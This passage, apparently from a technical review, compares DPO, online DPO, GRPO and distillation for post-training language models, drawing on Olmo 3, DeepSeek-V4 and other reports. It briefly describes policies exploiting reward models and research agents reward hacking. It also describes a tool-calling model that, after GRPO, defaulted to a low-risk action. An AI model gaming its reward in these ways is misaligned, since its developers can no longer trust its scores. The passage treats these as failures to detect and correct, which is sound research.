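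Real budgets are often much larger than this one. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) uses GRPO with 128 prompts per batch, 16 rollouts per prompt and up to 12,288 tokens per rollout, so a single batch can reach 25 million tokens.

Long responses also leave hardware idle. Ettinger and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with 20 machines generating rollouts and 8 training, and the training machines still spent 75% of their time waiting for data. Loading new parameters into the generating machines without stopping them helped most, more than doubling the speed. The start and end of one rollout can then come from different versions of the policy, so even this RL run was not strictly on-policy.

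The RL stage used far more compute in total than the DPO stage. A set of DPO runs on the same model at different learning rates took about 18 hours in all, with 64 GPUs per run, so each run used at most 1,150 GPU-hours. The last stretch of RL took 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours, which comes to $226,000 at the developers' assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. The DPO figure excludes the compute used to generate the preference pairs.

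### Only a fixed set of human comparisons

Offline DPO is the obvious place to start, because it takes little compute and needs no new judgements. If people or other models wrote the responses, fine-tuning on the preferred ones first can help, as it did in Xu and colleagues' safety experiment. More data does not always help, since Ettinger and colleagues found that scores on a chat test and a logic test stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs.

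A fixed set of comparisons can also be used for online training, because it can train a reward model to label new responses. A round of online DPO is worth trying if this reward model ranks the policy's own responses more accurately than the policy's implicit reward does. In Swamy and colleagues' summarisation runs, such a round added nearly 10 points to a policy that had already been trained on the same comparisons.

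A developer can check the reward model by asking people to label a few hundred new pairs from the DPO policy. With 400 pairs, the standard error of a judge's measured accuracy is about 2.4 percentage points, so a 10-point gap between the two judges would be clear. If the reward model has no advantage, or the original labels are so noisy that it is often wrong, the developer should stay with offline DPO.

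### A cheap and reliable verifier

When a rule can check answers, online training has an advantage, because every new rollout adds information that no stored dataset contains. Either loss will work, but GRPO is slightly simpler because it uses the rule's scores directly and can run without a reference model.

The rule may take little compute to run but still take work to prepare. For many of their programming problems, Ettinger and colleagues had to generate both solutions and tests. They kept a problem only if its solution passed more than 80% of the tests, and then discarded the tests it failed.

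The pass rate determines whether online training works here. Before training their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the Olmo developers sampled eight answers to each prompt and removed prompts with a pass rate above 62.5%. During training, they also dropped groups of answers that all received the same reward, and kept sampling until the batch was full.

The choice would reverse if pass rates were close to zero, because neither GRPO nor online DPO can reinforce a correct answer that the policy never produces. The developer would then do better to train first on solutions from people or a stronger model, and return to online training once the policy sometimes succeeds.

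### A reward model that can be exploited

The deciding factor here is how far the policy can move before the reward model's scores stop tracking quality. Neither loss prevents the policy from exploiting the reward model. The safest way to benefit from fresh samples is probably to train in short rounds with a KL penalty, using whichever loss is convenient. Between rounds, people or a judge not used in training can compare the new responses with the previous ones, and their labels can correct the reward model.

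If the reward rises while results on these independent comparisons get worse, the developer should stop and relabel. If the results get worse in the first round, offline training on the original labels is the better option.

A varied set of prompts also helps. When Ettinger and colleagues ran RL only on prompts with checkable instructions, the model followed such instructions better but did worse on AlpacaEval. Mixing in other tasks, including chat scored by an LLM, avoided most of this trade-off, even though the model earned less reward on each kind of task during training. They also removed the KL term and saw no over-optimisation. This is only weak evidence about learned rewards, because rules scored about four-fifths of their prompts.

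Training on a narrow set of prompts can also harm tool use. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company's model that learned to call software functions through supervised fine-tuning and GRPO. After the first GRPO runs, the model defaulted to a low-risk action and became worse at recognising requests that none of its functions could handle. In a test with a 32-billion-parameter model, adding such requests to the training data raised the score on this skill from 78.3 to 88.5.

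### Long agent tasks with slow rollouts

An agent that searches the web or runs programs may need many minutes for one attempt, so the choice depends on how long a batch of attempts takes compared with an update. Suppose a batch takes 25 minutes and an update takes 2. If the developer generates new attempts before each update, twenty updates take 9 hours. If the developer generates the attempts for ten updates at once, with enough machines to finish them all in 25 minutes, the same twenty updates take 90 minutes. The search fees don't change, because the number of attempts is the same.

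Slow rollouts therefore favour training in rounds. A developer can fine-tune on stored sessions, collect many of the model's own attempts in parallel, and run DPO on pairs of good and bad attempts, as Zhou and colleagues did for OffSeeker. GRPO with clipping might do as well, since it tolerated a delay of ten updates in Mroueh and colleagues' mathematics runs, but it may tolerate less delay on long agent tasks.

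A change in the kind of mistake the agent makes would reverse this choice. If the agent has learned to open the right documents but now misreads them, earlier attempts contain few examples of misreading. The developer should then collect new attempts more often, or at every step if the budget allows.

The reward needs checking as well. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) identifies reward hacking as the common failure in this kind of training, and distinguishes verifying that the agent really took the recorded actions from verifying that its evidence is sound. Even with faster rollouts and an accurate log, an agent can still earn a reward for confidently retrieving an outdated fact from an old copy of a web page.

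### What developers do

Many developers use both kinds of training, one after the other. According to Lambert, who also worked on Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning teaches the model the format of a conversation, preference training mostly shapes its style, and RL with verifiable rewards improves it on tasks with checkable answers. He credits Tülu 3 (2024) with bringing this kind of RL to general instruction-following models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) used the same sequence of fine-tuning, DPO and RL.

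Olmo 3 keeps the sequence but uses DPO for more than style. In each pair for the reasoning model, the better response came from Qwen3-32B and the worse one from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter development model on the better responses alone lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the pairs raised it from 70.3 to 72.9, so the contrast between the responses was evidently useful.

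This is a good result for offline data that the policy did not write, although such data worked less well in Tang and colleagues' experiments. The size of the quality gap between the responses in each pair may explain some of the difference. When Ettinger and colleagues built pairs for their chat model using only strong models, the new data did no better than their old data. Including weaker responses improved the results.

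They also tested whether the reasoning model needs both stages. The table shows the average over ten tests and the scores on three of them: AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench for programming, and IFEval for following precise instructions.

| Training | Average | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
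| Fine-tuning, RL | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO, RL | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

The full sequence has the best average. DPO gives RL a better starting point, but on these averages RL adds 1.4 points after DPO and 1.8 without it, although the developers write that RL brings greater improvements after DPO. These are single evaluations, and they don't show how much the results would vary if training were repeated.

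The two stages seem to contribute different things. DPO helped most with programming and competition mathematics, and RL helped most with instruction following. With 32 attempts at each AIME problem, the DPO model also solved more problems at least once than the fine-tuned model, so it gave RL more correct answers to reinforce. Zhao and colleagues offer a general reason for combining stages this way: outside responses can show a model behaviour it would rarely produce itself, and its own rollouts show which mistakes it still makes.

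A later training stage can also undo gains from an earlier one. DPO raised the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's AlpacaEval score from 69.1 to 78.6, but the score had fallen back to 69.1 by the end of the extended RL run. Over the same RL training, the model's score on IFBench, a harder test of following precise instructions, rose from 34.4 to 68.1.

Other developers use only one of the two. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters that went from fine-tuning to online DPO. The current policy generated two responses to each prompt, and a reward model selected the better one. According to the developers, this matched human preferences significantly better than offline DPO and was especially useful against responses that never end. That makes sense, because a stored dataset is unlikely to contain a new model's particular faults.

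*K2-Think* (2025) used GRPO after fine-tuning, on nearly 92,000 prompts with verifiable answers, and its developers cite lower complexity and cost than RL from human preferences. In *StatLLaMA* (2026), a small project on statistics, the developers tried GRPO first but then chose DPO, partly to avoid a reward model and RL's more complex updates. From the same starting model, DPO scored within a point of the best GRPO run on each of three tests, so DPO's main advantage may have been its simplicity.

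*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trains separate experts for mathematics, programming and other fields, each with fine-tuning and GRPO. It then combines them through on-policy distillation, in which a single student model generates responses and learns to match the experts' token probabilities on them by minimising the reverse KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π_teacher). KL-penalised RL minimises the same quantity with the optimal policy π* in place of the teacher. Fresh samples can therefore be used with a third kind of loss, which is neither RL with a reward nor preference training but has a closely related objective.

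Distillation also has a memory problem, because the expert models that serve as teachers are all large. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes how DeepSeek-V4's training system loads each teacher's parameters only when it needs them.

A method's popularity is only weak evidence that it is better. Developers inherit recipes, as Olmo 3's did from its predecessors, and they have different goals and budgets. Ettinger and colleagues say that RL experiments were too slow and expensive to test every choice, and they developed their recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer before applying it to the larger model. Their DPO and RL stages differ in prompts, responses and judges as well as in the loss. To find out whether the last stage needs a policy gradient, a developer would have to rerun it using online DPO with the same prompts and verifiers.
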